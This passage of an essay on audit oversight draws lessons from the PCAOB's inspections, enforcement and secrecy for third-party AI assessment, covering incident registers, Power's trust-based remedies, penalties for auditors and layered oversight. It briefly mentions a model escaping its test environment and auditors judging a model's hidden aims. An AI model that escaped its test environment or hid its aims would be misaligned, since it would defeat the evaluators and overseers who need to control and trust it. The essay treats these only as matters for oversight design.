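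That calculation rules out luck but doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections weakened, and the article describes its own suspicion as speculative. The rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff found that audits had improved at a broad range of firms in 2025, but the PCAOB is the same overseer whose inspections may have weakened.

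Penalties have become rarer. The PCAOB completed 28 audit cases in 2025 before its chair left in July and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. More than 98% of the year's fines in these cases came before the chair left.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps most of the process secret. Audit firms may challenge draft findings in private, and nobody else learns what the board removed. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to act quickly, but the public can't judge whether they fixed the problems. A similar body for AI should publish its draft findings and its reasons for dropping any of them, withholding only dangerous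 details.

The PCAOB may also be moving further from the accounts. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspections should concentrate on each firm's quality-control system, because "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements". Inspectors would then mainly check the controls over auditors, who already rely partly on the client's controls over its accounts, so the inspections would add a higher level of control of control.

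Logothetis has a fair point that a handful of files, not chosen as a statistical sample, reveals little about a whole firm. He also promised to keep inspecting files and to make the choice of files less predictable. But PCAOB staff have discussed inspecting smaller samples at firms judged to be low-risk and relying in part on those firms' own testing, according to Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026). The PCAOB (2026) stresses that its board has not adopted these ideas.

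However, Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* that the board has relaxed its standard for firms' quality controls before the standard has taken effect. According to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, the SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard applies from 15 December 2026.

### Comparing opinions with incidents

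An inspector who reads an audit file can learn whether the auditor had enough evidence, but this doesn't establish whether the auditor's opinion was correct. For AI, a public register could list every serious incident beside the last auditor's opinion of the system involved, which would make it harder for auditors to keep a good reputation just by being well known.

The register would take years to reveal much about rare disasters. Suppose an auditor gives each of 50 systems a 2% chance of a serious incident within a year, when the true figure is 6%. The auditor would expect one incident on average, when the true average is three. Even if the auditor were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more incidents. Six companies with one audit each per year would take more than eight years to provide 50 cases.

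The register should therefore include smaller events, such as a model that gets out of a test environment or an alert that nobody reads. It would then depend on companies to report honestly, and they could leave out awkward events by classing them as minor. Auditors might also avoid the most dangerous companies to protect their scores, so the register would work better if a third party assigned auditors to companies.

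### Reading the report and arguing with it

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. It says New York's hiring law seems too narrow to change what employers do.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary, which the auditor would state is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove. This would have been useful for METR's heavily redacted November assessment.

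The company could also correct errors in a draft and put its objections on the record. People exposed to the harm also need a way to object, and auditors should have to answer their objections in public, or the right to comment will become a formality. Outside researchers can object most effectively by running their own tests. Brundage and colleagues want to protect researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. That protection would need limits, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and some test results would help an attacker.

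### Power's own remedies

Most of these designs are based on distrust of the auditor, the company or both, whereas Power's remedies rely more on trust. In his 2004 lecture, he wanted organisations to develop a "second order capacity" to challenge their own control systems by regularly asking what the controls achieve and what harm they do. An AI company could ask its staff which checks had found a real problem in the past year and which had only taken time away from looking for problems.

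Power also wanted workplaces where people could admit mistakes without blame, and "safe havens" where professionals could give an honest judgement that might later prove wrong. His earlier pamphlet argued for more local and qualitative checks by people who know the work. He called his suggestions idealistic and underdeveloped. He accepted that somebody would have to deal with "outright rogues", but wanted the public to tolerate honest failure.

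This conflicts with strict independence and penalties. Power would expect an auditor who fears punishment to write only what is safe, and the many missing conclusions in the platform audits support him. But Gujarat's auditors invented readings when they had little reason to fear punishment.

The disagreement over penalties depends partly on why auditors give bad opinions. Penalties help if the auditor wants to please a client, but may do harm if the auditor is afraid of being wrong. It also depends on whether the report can be checked against a right answer, which is possible for smoke but not yet for a model's hidden aims. An auditor punished for misjudging those aims would probably stop giving opinions on them.

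It seems best to punish auditors who invent or conceal evidence, and to protect those who publish their reasons and turn out to be mistaken. But it is not always clear which treatment an auditor deserves. The positive conclusion on X's faulty advertisement archive, for example, could have been an honest misjudgement or negligence. An auditor who knows that somebody will later decide which it was may still choose to say nothing.

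Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors from some lawsuits if the auditors follow established best practice. On Power's argument, that condition could be dangerous, because auditors would be safest from lawsuits if they all took the same standard steps, whether or not those steps suited the case.

Local knowledge is hard to combine with independence, since an evaluator who stays long enough to hear the staff's warnings will also make friends there. Brundage and colleagues would bar people who own shares in the company from the lead role, but let recent employees do narrow technical work for an outside team. A company could also keep a resident evaluator and have someone with no friends there re-test the main findings every year, though that person would know less about the company.

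### Who audits the last auditor?

Any new overseer also needs someone to oversee it. In American accounting, a new administration could change both the PCAOB and the SEC, which oversees it, within months. To make this harder in AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments should appoint and remove an oversight body's board members, and that its funding should come from several sources. However, the governments may disagree, and a deadlocked board would do little to stop a dangerous model.

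Extra layers of review help least when reviewers at each layer read the files from the layer below, since one convincing false file could mislead them all. Repeating a dangerous-capability test examines the model itself, so one person who does this may provide more assurance than three committees that review the report, provided the test measures the right thing.

Checks can also come from people with different interests. An insurer, a rival laboratory, a university researcher and a worried employee would find it hard to agree on a false story. If auditors publish enough evidence, any of these people can challenge them without waiting to be appointed. The public still has to trust somebody, but not one particular body.

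The chain of checks can stop when another check would cost more than it is likely to save. If a check costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of exposing a false report, it is worth doing when exposing the report would prevent more than $50 million of harm. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon easily justifies such a check, but one employer's hiring tool probably does not.
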